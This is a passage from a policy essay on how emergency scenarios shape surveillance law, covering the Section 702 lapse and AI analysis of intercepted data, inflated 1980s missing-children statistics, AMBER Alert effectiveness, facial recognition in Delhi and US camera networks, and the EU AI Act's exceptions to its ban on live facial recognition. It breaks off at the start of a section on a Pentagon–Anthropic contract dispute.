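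The agencies kept collecting, so a quiet summer does not show that the country can do without Section 702. It disproved only the narrower prediction that collection would end abruptly on the statute's expiry date. Officials could have known this beforehand by reading the transition clause, and some evidently did. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, said on the day of the vote that he guessed the programme would continue.

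The House vote also did not show that members had weighed the warnings and found them exaggerated. Some, like the Republican Thomas Massie, had always insisted on a warrant requirement. But most Democrats, including strong supporters of the programme, were protesting against President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with little experience of intelligence, as acting director of national intelligence. Himes said that giving Pulte the power to search for Americans would be like "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old". This is also a vivid scenario, since Pulte could in theory have ordered such searches but nobody could say how likely that was. EPIC disputed that Pulte was the only cause, since Congress had been unable to pass a long renewal even before his appointment was known.

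Leaders of both parties called the surveillance power indispensable but made its renewal conditional on other demands. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had said the country could not go six months without it, yet in July he was still holding out for a satisfactory permanent director. Trump had said the military "desperately needs" it, but five days after it lapsed he announced that he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill. Perhaps they knew that collection was continuing and felt free to bargain. Either way, their conduct is better evidence than their speeches of how much danger they saw in June.

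### Artificial intelligence and the next deadline

Before the lapse, it was mostly critics who brought AI into the debate. On 14 April, Scott (2026) warned in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* that the government wanted to use AI to analyse data on Americans that it had gathered through foreign surveillance and from data brokers, firms that sell personal information. Two days later, Wyden told the Senate that he had asked several leading AI companies whether agencies could use their products this way, and that none had denied it. He also quoted the head of an AI company with a Pentagon contract, who had warned that AI could assemble scattered, harmless-looking records into a picture of anyone's life.

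The worry makes sense. Reading is slow, so most of the messages the government holds go unread. A language model could read all of them and report whatever looked interesting, without anybody having chosen an American to search for. The rules on searching Section 702 data were written for an agent who types in a name and writes down a reason. The court had just ruled that picking people out with a filter counts as a search, a ruling the administration planned to appeal, and a model that sorts messages raises the same question on a larger scale. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argued in July that using language models erodes the rules protecting Americans.

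Critics have offered more evidence that agencies could use AI models to search surveillance data than that they are doing so. A company that does not deny its product could be used this way has not confirmed that anyone is doing it, and Wyden's critics could fairly ask for the evidence behind his warning, as he does for theirs. But the public learned about the bulk collection of phone records seven years after a court approved it, so the lack of a public example is only mildly reassuring. Requiring agencies to record what they ask a model to look for, as they must for a search by name, would take little effort and would provide the missing evidence.

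Arguments about AI did not decide anything in Congress, where the autumn debate was again about timing. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants a renewal before then because he expects "a very different 702" from the new Congress. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that the Republican senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 12 November, 27 groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, asked congressional leaders not to do this, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). The matter was still open on 20 November, when Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before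 New Congress*, reported that Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform.

The court's approval runs out on 17 March 2027. If Congress has passed nothing by then, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on evidence that the target is an agent of a foreign power. The government had 349,823 targets in 2025. Many of them would not meet that standard, and no court could process so many applications. This deadline is much more serious than the one on 12 June, and officials who warn about it will be speaking to members of Congress who remember the last warning.

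## Missing children and the search of every face

For several years in the 1980s, American campaigners, journalists and members of Congress repeated an estimate of stranger abductions that was hundreds of times too high for the crime they were describing. Their claims should have been easier to check than those about Section 702, few of which outsiders could check because the evidence was secret. Parents report missing children to the police, and the files are not classified.

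### The fifty thousand

Etan Patz, who was six, disappeared in Manhattan on 25 May 1979, the first time his parents let him walk to the school bus alone. In July 1981 Adam Walsh, also six, disappeared from a department store in Hollywood, Florida, and two weeks later fishermen found his severed head in a canal. Adam's parents became the best-known campaigners for missing children. In 1982 Congress opened the FBI's computer to reports of missing children, and in 1984 it provided for a national clearinghouse. The new National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) took on that role.

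By 1985 companies were printing the faces of missing children on milk cartons, grocery bags and utility bills. That March President Reagan asked newspapers to publish more of them as a "mission of mercy" (Associated Press, 2019). Campaigners said that 1.5 million children disappeared each year, that strangers kidnapped as many as 50,000 of them, and that abductors killed as many as 4,000.

Diana Griego, a 25-year-old in her first month at the *Denver Post*, had to write a feature about a dentist who implanted coded microdots in children's teeth in case they were kidnapped. She wondered whether this was necessary. According to Time's *Old-Fashioned Pickax Journalism*, she called the FBI and several private groups and found that nobody could back up the numbers on missing children. The resulting investigation appeared in May 1985 and won a Pulitzer Prize. It showed that most missing children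 were runaways or the subject of custody disputes.

The Los Angeles Times' *Hysteria Inflates Estimates of Missing Children* (1985) found that the FBI had 67 cases of children kidnapped by strangers in 1984, and that NCMEC had firm records of 142. Child Find, the oldest missing-children group, had strongly supported the figure of 50,000 but now put the number below 600. FBI spokesman Bill Carter pointed out that more than 50,000 American soldiers died in Vietnam and that almost everyone knew someone killed there, so he asked people whether they knew an abducted child. The claim of 4,000 murders was also too high, because there were only about 900 homicides of children under 15 nationwide each year, including those not committed by strangers.

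Some of the inflation came from bad arithmetic. In March 1985 police entered 27,489 reports of missing juveniles in the FBI's computer and removed 27,520, including some from earlier months. Some groups multiplied a month's entries by twelve, ignored the removals, and announced more than 300,000 missing children.

The larger problem was the definition. The sociologist Joel Best's *Threatened Children* examined how campaigners combined compelling examples, frightening statistics and expanding definitions. They illustrated the problem with a murdered boy but measured it with a total made up mostly of runaways. NCMEC later lowered its estimate of stranger abductions to between 4,000 and 20,000 a year. The range was wide because the number depended on whether it included children whom a stranger held briefly and molested. People kept quoting 50,000, as one would expect in an availability cascade.

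James Wootton, a Justice Department official responsible for juvenile justice, accepted that many of the figures were inflated. He worried that children would stop trusting adults, but thought the publicity could do good by making people aware of the risk. That defence is weaker than it sounds, because exaggerated figures also influence which risks people focus on. Parents who lined up to have their children fingerprinted were preparing for the rarest way a child goes missing.

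### What the official counts found

The 1984 law also ordered the government to count missing children periodically. The second of the resulting studies, known as NISMART, estimated how many children were missing from their parents or other carers in 1999, and later studies have used much the same definitions.

| Category | What it covers | Children missing in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway or thrownaway | A child leaves home or stays away overnight without permission, or an adult in the household tells the child to go | 628,900 |
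| Benign explanation | A misunderstanding that alarms the carer enough to call the police | 374,700 |
| Lost, stranded or injured | A child who cannot get home or make contact | 198,300 |
| Family abduction | A relative takes or keeps a child in breach of custody rights, and hides the child or tries to prevent contact | 117,200 |
| Nonfamily abduction | Somebody else takes a child by force or threat or holds one for at least an hour, or lures a younger child and hides them | 33,000 |

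Together these come to roughly 1.3 million children, so the campaigners' 1.5 million was about right for children whose parents did not know where they were. The 50,000 is also close to the study's count of 58,200 nonfamily abductions, which includes cases in which nobody missed the child. That count would include a man forcing a girl into a room and keeping her there for an hour, which is a serious crime but not what people pictured when they heard about Adam Walsh.

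Researchers define a "stereotypical kidnapping" as one in which a stranger or slight acquaintance abducts a child and keeps the child overnight, takes them at least 50 miles, demands a ransom, intends to keep them permanently, or kills them. *Child Victims of Stereotypical Kidnappings Known to Law Enforcement in 2011* (Wolak, Finkelhor and Sedlak, 2016) estimated 105 victims in 2011, or about one American child in 700,000, compared with 115 victims in 1997. Half of the 2011 crimes were sexually motivated attacks on girls aged 12 to 17, who rarely featured in the campaign of the 1980s.

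The latest estimate is higher but much less certain. *Fourth National Incidence Studies of Missing, Abducted, Runaway and Thrownaway Children (NISMART‐4)* (Sedlak, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) puts the number for 2019 at 182, with a range from 52 to 306. The sample of police agencies contained only 28 victims, and cases from four small jurisdictions, each weighted to represent many others, accounted for 117 of the 182. In the large jurisdictions that the survey covers every time, the count fell from 49 to 27. The researchers concluded that the data showed no change in the rate. Even 306 is less than a hundredth of the figure that Griego set out to check.

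Fewer of these kidnappings now seem to end in murder. Wolak and colleagues found that abductors killed 40% of the victims in 1997 (roughly 46 children) and 8% in 2011 (roughly eight). Police recovered 92% alive in 2011, up from 57%. Mobile phones and the internet helped police solve the crimes against two-thirds of the victims. The data cannot show that phones caused the improvement, but phones are a more likely cause than facial-recognition street cameras, which American police hardly used in 2011.

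### AMBER Alerts

The United States already has an emergency measure for these rare cases. In January 1996 a man in a pickup truck seized nine-year-old Amber Hagerman from her bicycle in Arlington, Texas. Her body was found four days later, and the murder remains unsolved. A local resident suggested that radio stations could broadcast descriptions of abducted children, and the idea grew into AMBER Alerts, a national system that uses road signs, television and mobile phones. Federal guidelines recommend that police issue an alert only if they believe a child under 18 has been abducted and is in imminent danger of serious injury or death, and if they can describe the child and the abduction well enough for the public to help.

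The U.S. Department of Justice's *AMBER Alert* page credits the system with recovering 1,312 children by the end of 2025. Timothy Griffin, a criminologist at the University of Nevada, Reno, has studied for nearly two decades how many recovered children were in danger. In *Empirical Examination of AMBER Alert Successes* (2010), he reviewed 333 publicised successes and found that alerts rarely rescued children from clearly life-threatening situations.

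He and two colleagues later tried a more systematic test. Griffin, Williams and Kadleck (2022), in *AMBER Alert Effectiveness Reexamined*, used news reports to reconstruct 472 alerts issued in the United States and Canada between 2012 and 2015, recording who took the child, what happened, and whether the alert contributed. Among children who came home safely, they compared those an alert had helped to find with those it had not. If alerts were saving children from killers, the first group should have had more dangerous abductors, but the researchers found the groups alike on everything they could measure. The abductor's relationship to the child was the best predictor of the child's fate.

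*How Many Lives Do Amber Alerts Really Save?*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, describes an earlier sample of 448 alerts in which more than 95% of the children came back alive and nearly 90% were physically unharmed. Alerts contribute to about one recovery in four. NBC Connecticut reports similar NCMEC figures for 2023, when alerts led directly to 49 of 183 recoveries. Relatives committed 59% of that year's abductions, and family abductors seldom intend to kill the child.

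Speed is the other difficulty. Among abducted children who are murdered, about three in four die within three hours. In 2023, 60% of the alerts with known timing took police more than three hours to issue. Some of the delay occurs because officers need time to establish that a case meets the guidelines.

John Bischoff of NCMEC, which helps run the system, made the reasonable point to NBC Connecticut that researchers have the benefit of hindsight, which police lack. A father who has taken his daughter in a custody dispute may be harmless or may be about to kill her, and an officer has to decide before anyone knows which. An Ontario police officer who debated Griffin added that alerts aim to prevent any criminal harm, not only murder. In 11 of the 49 successes in 2023, the abductor let the child go after learning of the alert.

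Tamara Asher, who now sits on the board of NCMEC, was 16 when a man abducted her at gunpoint and held her for nearly 24 hours. She was rescued after a driver who had seen the alert on a highway sign spotted the vehicle. Griffin's comparison of averages could easily miss a few cases like hers each year, and news reports often leave out how dangerous an abductor was.

A few cases might be enough to justify the alerts, because they cost little. If each alert reaches three million phones and takes ten seconds of each owner's attention, valued at $20 an hour, it costs about $167,000, and the 185 alerts of 2023 cost about $31 million. At $15 million per life, the figure the Cato Institute used for counterterrorism, the alerts would have to save about two children a year to be worth it, or one in 25 of the official successes. Griffin's research makes it doubtful that they save that many every year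 but doesn't rule it out, and children whom alerts spare from assault count as well.

His case is stronger against the way officials describe the alerts. Jessup and Miller (2015), in *Fear, Hype, and Stereotypes*, class the system as "crime control theater", a public response that appears to control crime but doesn't, and argue that overselling it makes parents fear strangers more than the relatives who commit most abductions. Overselling the alerts also makes it seem that a child will die if officials decline to issue one. In October 2023 Wisconsin officials declined to issue an alert for five-year-old Prince McCree because they knew too little about a suspect, and he was found dead the next day. Nobody knows whether an alert would have saved him. Police are more likely to label Black children as runaways, which excludes them from alerts.

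### Three thousand children in four days

In April 2018 newspapers around the world reported that police in Delhi had used facial recognition to find nearly 3,000 missing children in four days. The High Court had asked the police to test the software, and a government ministry told the court in an affidavit, quoted in Daily Excelsior's *Facial recognition system helps trace 3,000 missing children in 4 days*, that they had run it on 45,000 children living in children's homes and recognised 2,930 of them. The World Economic Forum's *India is using facial-recognition to reunite missing children with their families* (2018) introduced the news with the story of Saroo Brierley, the lost boy in the film *Lion*, and suggested that he might have been found almost immediately if he had gone missing today.

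The children in the trial were already living in institutions, not held by kidnappers, but nobody knew which families they belonged to. The software compared their photographs with those in a government database of missing children, without using street cameras. This is a good use for a computer, because comparing 45,000 faces with the 237,000 children listed as missing over several years in the World Economic Forum article would mean checking more than ten billion pairs, too many for any office to do by hand.

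The same number is why matches need checking. If the software wrongly matched only one pair in a million, it would produce about 10,700 false matches, more than three times the total the ministry reported. The affidavit's figure was for children "recognised", but most headlines reported them as found. A match can lead to a reunion only after someone confirms it with the family or by a DNA test.

The accuracy figures came later and got far less attention. In August 2018 the police told the High Court that the system was about 2% accurate. In 2019 the ministry told the court that accuracy was below 1% and that the software could not reliably tell boys from girls. It is unclear from the reports what these percentages measured. If 2% was the share of matches that proved correct, about 59 of the 2,930 would have been real. That would still have returned 59 children to their families, but it would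 not have supported headlines about the end of a national tragedy.

Delhi police went on to use the software for more than finding missing children. In December 2019 the *Indian Express* reported that they had used it to screen the crowd at a rally held by the prime minister, Narendra Modi, and had also filmed protests. The following March the home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that police had used facial recognition, with driving-licence and voter records, to identify more than 1,100 people after riots in the city. Some of those people may well have been rioters, but identifying them was a different purpose with different risks for innocent people, and the court had not considered it when it asked for help finding children.

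### A lost dog and a missing woman

Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, made the appeal with lost pets. In late 2025 it introduced a feature called Search Party and turned it on by default. The owner of a lost dog posts a photograph in Ring's app, and software looks for a similar dog in video from neighbours' outdoor cameras. If it finds one, the neighbour decides whether to share the clip. In a Super Bowl advertisement in February 2026, Ring told viewers that 10 million pets go missing every year and that Search Party had been reuniting more than one dog a day with its family.

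One dog a day is about one in 27,000 of the missing pets cited in the advertisement. Most lost dogs come home without Ring's help. In a 2012 survey by the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, owners had recovered 93% of their lost dogs, about half of them by searching the neighbourhood. The feature was new and may do better, but Ring did the counting itself and did not report how many of the dogs would have come back anyway.

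The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and the Democratic senator Ed Markey argued that a network able to look for a dog could soon look for a person. Ring had just begun selling a separate feature that recognises familiar faces. The company answered that Search Party did not process human biometrics and that owners stayed in control of their video. A few days after the advertisement, Ring cancelled a planned partnership with Flock Safety through which police could have asked Ring users for footage, saying the work would have taken more time and resources than expected. The news site 404 Media then published an internal email in which Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, described the technology as "first for finding dogs" and looked forward to a future with almost no neighbourhood crime. The email describes an ambition rather than a finished product, but it supports the critics'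 suspicion that finding dogs was a starting point.

Flock makes cameras that read the number plate of every passing car, and thousands of American police agencies can search one another's records. The company advertises the cameras for finding missing people, among other uses. In May 2025 a sheriff's officer in Johnson County, Texas, searched more than 83,000 of these cameras across the country for one woman, and gave the reason that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that his officers only wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock defended the search on the same grounds and accused its critics of spreading misinformation.

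In October 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation and 404 Media published documents from the case showing that the sheriff's office had opened a "death investigation" into the fetus on the day of the search and had asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman. Concern for her health may also have been genuine. But for five months the only explanation the public heard was that there had been an emergency, and it came from the two organisations with the most reason to prefer it.

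### What a camera network would have to achieve

Flock charges police roughly $3,000 a year for each camera, so the 83,000 cameras in the Texas search cost about $250 million a year. If a life is valued at $15 million, the cameras would have to save about 17 children a year to cover their cost through kidnappings alone. Abductors killed about eight victims of stereotypical kidnapping in 2011, so saving every one would not have been enough. In a year like 1997, the cameras would have to prevent more than a third of the murders, many of which happen before anyone calls the police. Rescuing children from abuse would add to the benefit. Even so, the case for such a network has to rest mainly on stolen cars and ordinary crime, and a council should ask about those even when the sales pitch is about a missing child.

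The cases in Delhi and Texas illustrate that these searches have drawbacks besides their expense. The system records every driver who passes, and an officer can later look any of them up for reasons unrelated to children.

A much narrower system would work almost as well for finding abducted children. When police know the car, as they often do in an AMBER Alert, a camera needs only to compare each passing plate with a short list and discard the rest. New Hampshire requires police to delete non-matching plates within three minutes. Deleting them that quickly prevents police from searching the hours before an alert, which matters when so many alerts are late, but keeping records for a day, rather than Flock's usual 30, would restore most of that ability. A true match still depends on somebody knowing the plate, and in about a quarter of the alert successes in 2023 a member of the public spotted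 the vehicle.

Face matching has its best record on a different kind of search, in which investigators already have a picture of a child who is being harmed. In the summer of 2023, a three-week American operation called Renewed Hope re-examined unsolved images of child sexual abuse with newer tools, including facial recognition. Homeland Security Investigations, which led the operation, says by its own count that it led to 311 probable identifications and the rescue of several children from continuing abuse. In these cases somebody had certainly committed a crime, and older methods had already failed. Investigators could check each match before acting, and they did not need street cameras.

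Most missing children need a different kind of help. Ohio police recorded 15,367 missing children in 2025, according to the Scioto Post. Half were runaways, and two had been abducted by strangers. Nearly 98% were safe by the end of the year. David Finkelhor, who has worked on the federal studies since the first one, argues that when parents are fighting over custody, bringing the child home generally does nothing to resolve the conflict, and that the response should include family therapy, mediation and child protection.

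## Terrorists, missing persons and the EU's facial recognition ban

The example of a missing child was also central to the debate over the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, the first broad law on AI. Article 5(1)(h) bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, and the ban has applied since February 2025. It has three exceptions, which let police look for missing people and the victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat or a terrorist attack, and track down people suspected of serious crimes. Legislators based the first two on emergency scenarios, and to write them into law they had to define terms that a storyteller can leave vague.

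The Act uses the term "real-time remote biometric identification", which also covers software that recognises people at a distance by their walk or voice, but the politicians argued mostly about facial recognition.

### From the draft to the deal

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft AI Act in April 2021. The draft already included a ban with three exceptions. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, wanted a complete ban but took the partial one as a sign that legislators were listening, as it recalled in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had to agree to the draft.

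Parliament voted on its version on 14 June 2023. The draft had no exceptions, and the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, proposed three: finding missing people (including children), preventing terrorist attacks, and identifying people who had committed crimes that carry at least three years in prison. The Irish Times opened its report by asking whether cameras should be allowed to scan the faces of passers-by to find a missing child. Members of Parliament (MEPs) rejected the exception for missing people by 300 votes to 268. The group's other amendments also failed.

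The case for an exception is that, under a complete ban, police who had a kidnapped child's photograph and good reason to think she was in a particular station could not use the software to look for her. American privacy advocates had struggled with a similar question about a kidnapped girl and encrypted emails, but a majority of the European Parliament's elected members accepted this uncomfortable consequence. They knew, though, that they would have to negotiate with national governments. A complete ban was a good position to bargain from, and some MEPs may have expected the exceptions to come back.

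The governments had been discussing the law in private for much longer. Investigate Europe, a team of journalists, analysed more than 100 documents from meetings of their ambassadors. In November 2022 France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence from the law had to be kept "at all costs". A year later France, Italy, Hungary and four other countries asked for a longer list of crimes that would justify a live search, and Greece wanted prisons and border areas left out of the ban. None of the ambassadors quoted by Investigate Europe mentions a missing child. The journalists were looking for loopholes and may have passed over such remarks. Still, the governments seem to have cared most about keeping wide discretion for their police and security services at all times.

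The final talks began on 6 December 2023. An official who was there told Investigate Europe that the negotiators got to the prohibitions at six in the morning, after a night spent on other subjects. Parliament's negotiators dropped their demand for a complete ban, and all three kinds of exception went into the law.

| Exception | Commission's draft, April 2021 | Failed amendments, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
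|---|---|---|---|
| Victims and missing people | Potential victims of crime, including missing children | Missing people, including children | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing people of any age |
| Threats | Specific, substantial and imminent threats to life or safety, or a terrorist attack | Terrorist attacks | Specific, substantial and imminent threats to life or safety, or a present or foreseeable terrorist attack |
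| Suspects | 32 types of crime, with a maximum sentence of at least three years | Crimes with a sentence of at least three years | 16 types of crime, with a maximum sentence of at least four years |

The exceptions narrowed in some ways and widened in others during the negotiations. The list of crimes halved, although seven governments had wanted a longer one. The clause on terrorism became looser because it covers "foreseeable" attacks, which need not be imminent. The negotiators took that word from EU Court of Justice rulings on phone and passenger data, which required concrete signs of a threat and not just a general fear of terrorism.

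The exception for suspects is the hardest to defend as an emergency measure, because the 16 crimes it covers include drug trafficking, armed robbery and environmental crime, and police may have been looking for the suspect for years. According to Recital 33 of the EU AI Act, one of the law's explanatory notes, legislators started from the offences covered by the European arrest warrant and considered which were most likely to need a live search. That is a reasonable way to shorten a list, but the need to find a missing child is not a reason to scan a crowd for a drug dealer.

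### What police have to do first

Police can use the Act's three exceptions only if their country has passed a law saying which ones apply, for which crimes, and who will approve the searches. A country can also set stricter rules or keep the complete ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that practice could differ a lot between countries, since each one also defines the crimes for itself.

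Even with a national law, police must satisfy several conditions:

- The search must be strictly necessary, and police may use it only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, within limits of time and place.
- They must first assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database, in a section that the public cannot see.
- A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, on the basis of objective evidence or clear indications.
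- Nobody may arrest a person, or take any other decision against them, only because the software reported a match.

The Act also requires officials to compare the harm that would follow if they did not use the system with the consequences for everyone's rights if they did, considering the seriousness, probability and scale of each. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* add that officials should check whether a less intrusive method would work. This is close to the decision rule set out earlier. Laws about emergencies rarely require officials to consider probability, although they can still meet this requirement with a word such as "high".

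In urgent cases, police may start a search before it is approved if they apply for approval within 24 hours. Recital 35 of the EU AI Act limits this to cases where getting approval first is "effectively and objectively impossible". The Commission counts the 24 hours from the system's first comparison. If the judge refuses, police must stop at once and delete everything they collected, including any database built for the search.

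This procedure combines a written exception with a warrant, and police have to report every use to two regulators, including those that found nobody. Still, a search that starts in the morning and finishes by evening can be over before a judge has seen the request. Deleting the data then protects people from later uses of it, but the police will already have scanned everyone who walked past.

### The Commission's examples

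The Commission's February 2025 guidelines are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. They are still the fullest account of what the exceptions are supposed to mean, because the Commission works through invented cases.

In one scenario, a kidnapper has taken a child, and there are concrete signs that he plans to move the child by car. Police may run a live search for the child, but only within a defined area and period. This is the scenario MEPs voted on, with limits added. It leaves out some of the practical difficulty, since a camera would need a clear view of a child in a moving car. If police know the car, a number-plate reader would probably find it sooner.

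The Commission is strict about searches that no particular emergency has prompted. In another example, police park a van with cameras outside a stadium during a European Championship match and compare the crowd with a general watchlist. The list includes people suspected of crimes ranging from serious offences to burglary, people of interest to the intelligence services, and vulnerable people with mental health problems. The Commission would prohibit this because nothing connects the people on the list to the match, even though some of them would qualify for a search. London's police, who are outside the EU, run live searches in much this way. Most of the arrests they credit to the cameras would have been impossible under this reading, a real loss that the EU's legislators accepted.

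A third example concerns a man running around a park with a knife, shouting extremist slogans and looking for people to attack. The Commission would let police use live facial recognition to identify and locate him. The emergency is real and the legal conditions are met, but the software seems to add almost nothing. Officers can recognise a man who is shouting and waving a knife without a computer, and the system can identify him only if he is already in its database. A judge who carefully applied the Act's test of strict necessity might well refuse permission.

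In the most persuasive example, a terrorist attack kills twelve people at a Christmas market, and police search for the attacker with cameras at the nearby station and the stations its trains are heading to. This resembles the December 2016 attack in Berlin, when Anis Amri drove a lorry into a Christmas market, killed twelve people, and travelled through several countries before Italian police shot him four days later. A camera at a Berlin station filmed him soon after the attack. But police first arrested the wrong man and did not find Amri's identity papers in the lorry until the next day, so in the first hours they had no face to search for. They had previously watched him as a dangerous extremist, and a search for everyone they had listed as one might have picked him out, but it would have meant looking for hundreds of people, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the attack.

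### When the target has no name

The main legal question about the exception for threats became whether police must know whom they are looking for. In Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), the legal scholars Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas compared that exception with the ticking-bomb case. The Act allows a live search only for a "specifically targeted individual". Police looking for an abducted girl know who she is. The interrogators in the ticking-bomb story also know who the bomber is, but police who hear that somebody is about to set off a bomb may not, and that is when the pressure to search will be greatest. Giannini and Tas feared that police would then scan for people who are not formal suspects but whom somebody has decided to "target", a word the Act does not define.

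The guidelines came out two months later and partly confirmed the worry. The Commission accepted that police trying to prevent an attack need not know the identity of the person they are looking for. If they have information that a particular group will attack at a particular time and place, they may search for all of its known members. That is much narrower than scanning for anyone who looks suspicious, because it requires evidence about a plot and a list of people connected to it. Much will depend on how police draw up the list, since membership of a terrorist group is seldom documented and the official deciding whom to include will also be afraid of missing an attacker.

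Longer watchlists produce more false alarms, and if police search for 300 possible members of a network, at most a few will be on their way to commit the attack. The exception therefore permits its least accurate searches when officers will be most inclined to act on a match. The required human check matters most in these cases, but an officer who believes a bomb is about to go off may rush it.

### Cameras that have to be there already

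EDRi, which opposed the exceptions, also warned that the Act could become a blueprint for mass surveillance. An exception that police would use on only a few days a year seems to require cameras, software and trained operators all year round. This objection applies to emergency powers well beyond facial recognition, and Shue made the same point about trained torturers.

To follow the attacker in the Commission's Christmas market example, police need suitable cameras at the station near the market and at the stations its trains go to. For a large city, that could mean most of the main stations in the country, and nobody can know in advance which city the attacker will choose.

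The Act does little to prevent such a network. Its ban covers the use of live facial recognition, and the Commission confirms that police need no authorisation under the Act to install cameras capable of it. In one example, a police force installs them near places of worship, doctors' offices, and places popular with LGBT+ people. The Commission says the installation "as such is not prohibited", although indiscriminate use would be. The equipment must meet the rules for high-risk AI systems, and police must assess its effect on rights before they first use it. Once the cameras are installed, a later government that wanted to search for more kinds of people would only have to change or break the law.

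The objection is weaker for some of the exceptions than for others. If police expect a suspect at a festival, or have warning of an attack on a certain square, they can bring cameras on a van and take them away afterwards. A van is of little use in the first hours after a kidnapping, when police do not know where the child is, so the scenario that affects the public most strongly is also the one that would need a permanent network. Such kidnappings are too rare to justify a permanent network by themselves. A country that wanted the exceptions without the network could allow live searches only from mobile cameras, since the Act lets countries set stricter rules.

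The claim that the exceptions also require huge databases of faces is only partly right. Police can search for a missing child using a photograph from the parents. They need a large collection to identify a stranger or to look for anyone who belongs to a group.

EDRi's argument about accuracy has held up less well. Its 2024 guide cited trials in London in which the software was right about 19% of the time, but most of the alerts that police there act on are now correct. Better software at least partly addresses the complaint about mistaken arrests, but the fear that a government could identify everyone who attends a protest becomes more serious as the software improves.

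### Have the exceptions widened?

Critics predicted that the exceptions would spread. The first real test came in 2026, when the EU reopened the Act to simplify it. The amending law (Council of the EU, 2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5, one on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent and one on those that generate child sexual abuse material. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the ban on live facial recognition and its three exceptions stayed the same. Governments that had wanted a longer list of crimes in 2023 had a chance to ask again, and the list did not change. This is good evidence against the prediction in its simplest form, though it covers only the first eighteen months of the ban.

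The same amendments did delay some of the protections around it. Most of the rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems including those used in biometrics and law enforcement, citing the late arrival of technical standards and national regulators. The postponed rules include one requiring two trained people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The ban on acting against a person because of a match alone is in Article 5, so it still applies. EDRi objected in *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators had reopened key parts of the Act before those parts applied.

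The delay matters more for searches of recorded video, which Article 5 does not ban. Police may extract a face from street-camera footage and compare it with a database days or months later. The Act sets looser conditions for these retrospective searches than for live ones. Giannini and Tas point out that police can ask for approval up to 48 hours afterwards without showing that the case was urgent, and need no approval to identify a possible suspect for the first time. These conditions are also in one of the postponed sections, so they apparently will not apply until December 2027. Police must still obey EU data-protection law, which allows them to process face data only where strictly necessary.

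Retrospective searches are also much more common. According to a 2022 French Senate report, police ran more than 600,000 facial recognition searches in their criminal records database in 2021, or over 1,600 a day. Most of these are ordinary detective work, such as comparing an image from a robbery with photographs of people already on file, and many people would approve of them. But the same method can identify someone who went to a demonstration months earlier, and Giannini and Tas argue that this could discourage people from protesting at least as much as live cameras do. The emergency scenarios may help explain why retrospective searches got lighter rules, since finding a missing child or a bomber calls for a live search and so drew attention to that kind.

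The exclusion for national security is wider still. The 2021 draft excluded only military systems, but the final Act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security, whoever operates them, as France had wanted. Investigate Europe concluded that police could freely watch a climate protest if they had national security concerns. This is probably an overstatement, because a police force that also used the system for ordinary crime would be subject to the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice has said that governments must interpret national security narrowly and justify relying on it. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer whom Investigate Europe interviewed, also pointed out that national constitutions still protect people's rights. Even so, the Act does not require a judge to approve national security searches or police to report them, so a government that stretched the term would be hard to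 catch.

Hungary has come closest to what the critics feared. In March 2025 its parliament banned events that it considered to break the country's child-protection law, and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Budapest Pride was the obvious target. Attending was a minor offence, punishable by a fine. Searching for the marchers with live facial recognition would have been illegal under the Act, because the offence is not among the 16 crimes it lists. Comparing recordings afterwards would not have broken Article 5, though other European law might have forbidden it. In its guidelines, the Commission considers a similar case, in which police use recorded video to find the organiser of an unannounced protest. It concludes that the Act does not prohibit the search but that its necessity is "questionable". Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 with a very large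 crowd, and the police later announced that they would not penalise those who took part.

The Act has also stopped some searches. Czech police had used facial recognition at Prague airport since 2018, but turned it off in 2025, some months after the ban took effect, because no Czech law allowed it. EDRi had warned that the ban's exceptions would legalise a practice that no EU country had explicitly permitted. But police in Prague had already been using it without explicit permission, and the ban, even with its exceptions, restricted them more than the earlier lack of explicit rules had.

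A missing-person search can also fall outside the ban. The Act restricts police work, and in some countries the search for a missing adult is an administrative matter unless there are signs of a crime. Nor does the ban cover a charity that looks for missing children on its own initiative. General data-protection law applies in these cases and may be just as strict, but the searches do not need the ban's exception for missing people, even though missing people featured heavily in the debate.

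Annual reports should eventually make it clearer how often police rely on the exceptions. National regulators must send the Commission reports that include the number of requests for approval and their results, and the Commission must publish totals for the EU. This would reveal countries where judges approve every request or where most searches find nobody. The totals will leave out sensitive operational details and any searches that a government has classified as national security.

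## A missile question in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

EU legislators argued over their exceptions for more than two years and published the result. In the United States, limits on military use of the most capable AI models have come largely from contracts that officials and companies negotiate in private. Emil Michael asked his question about missiles during one of those negotiations, in which the two sides disagreed over two clauses.

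### The two clauses

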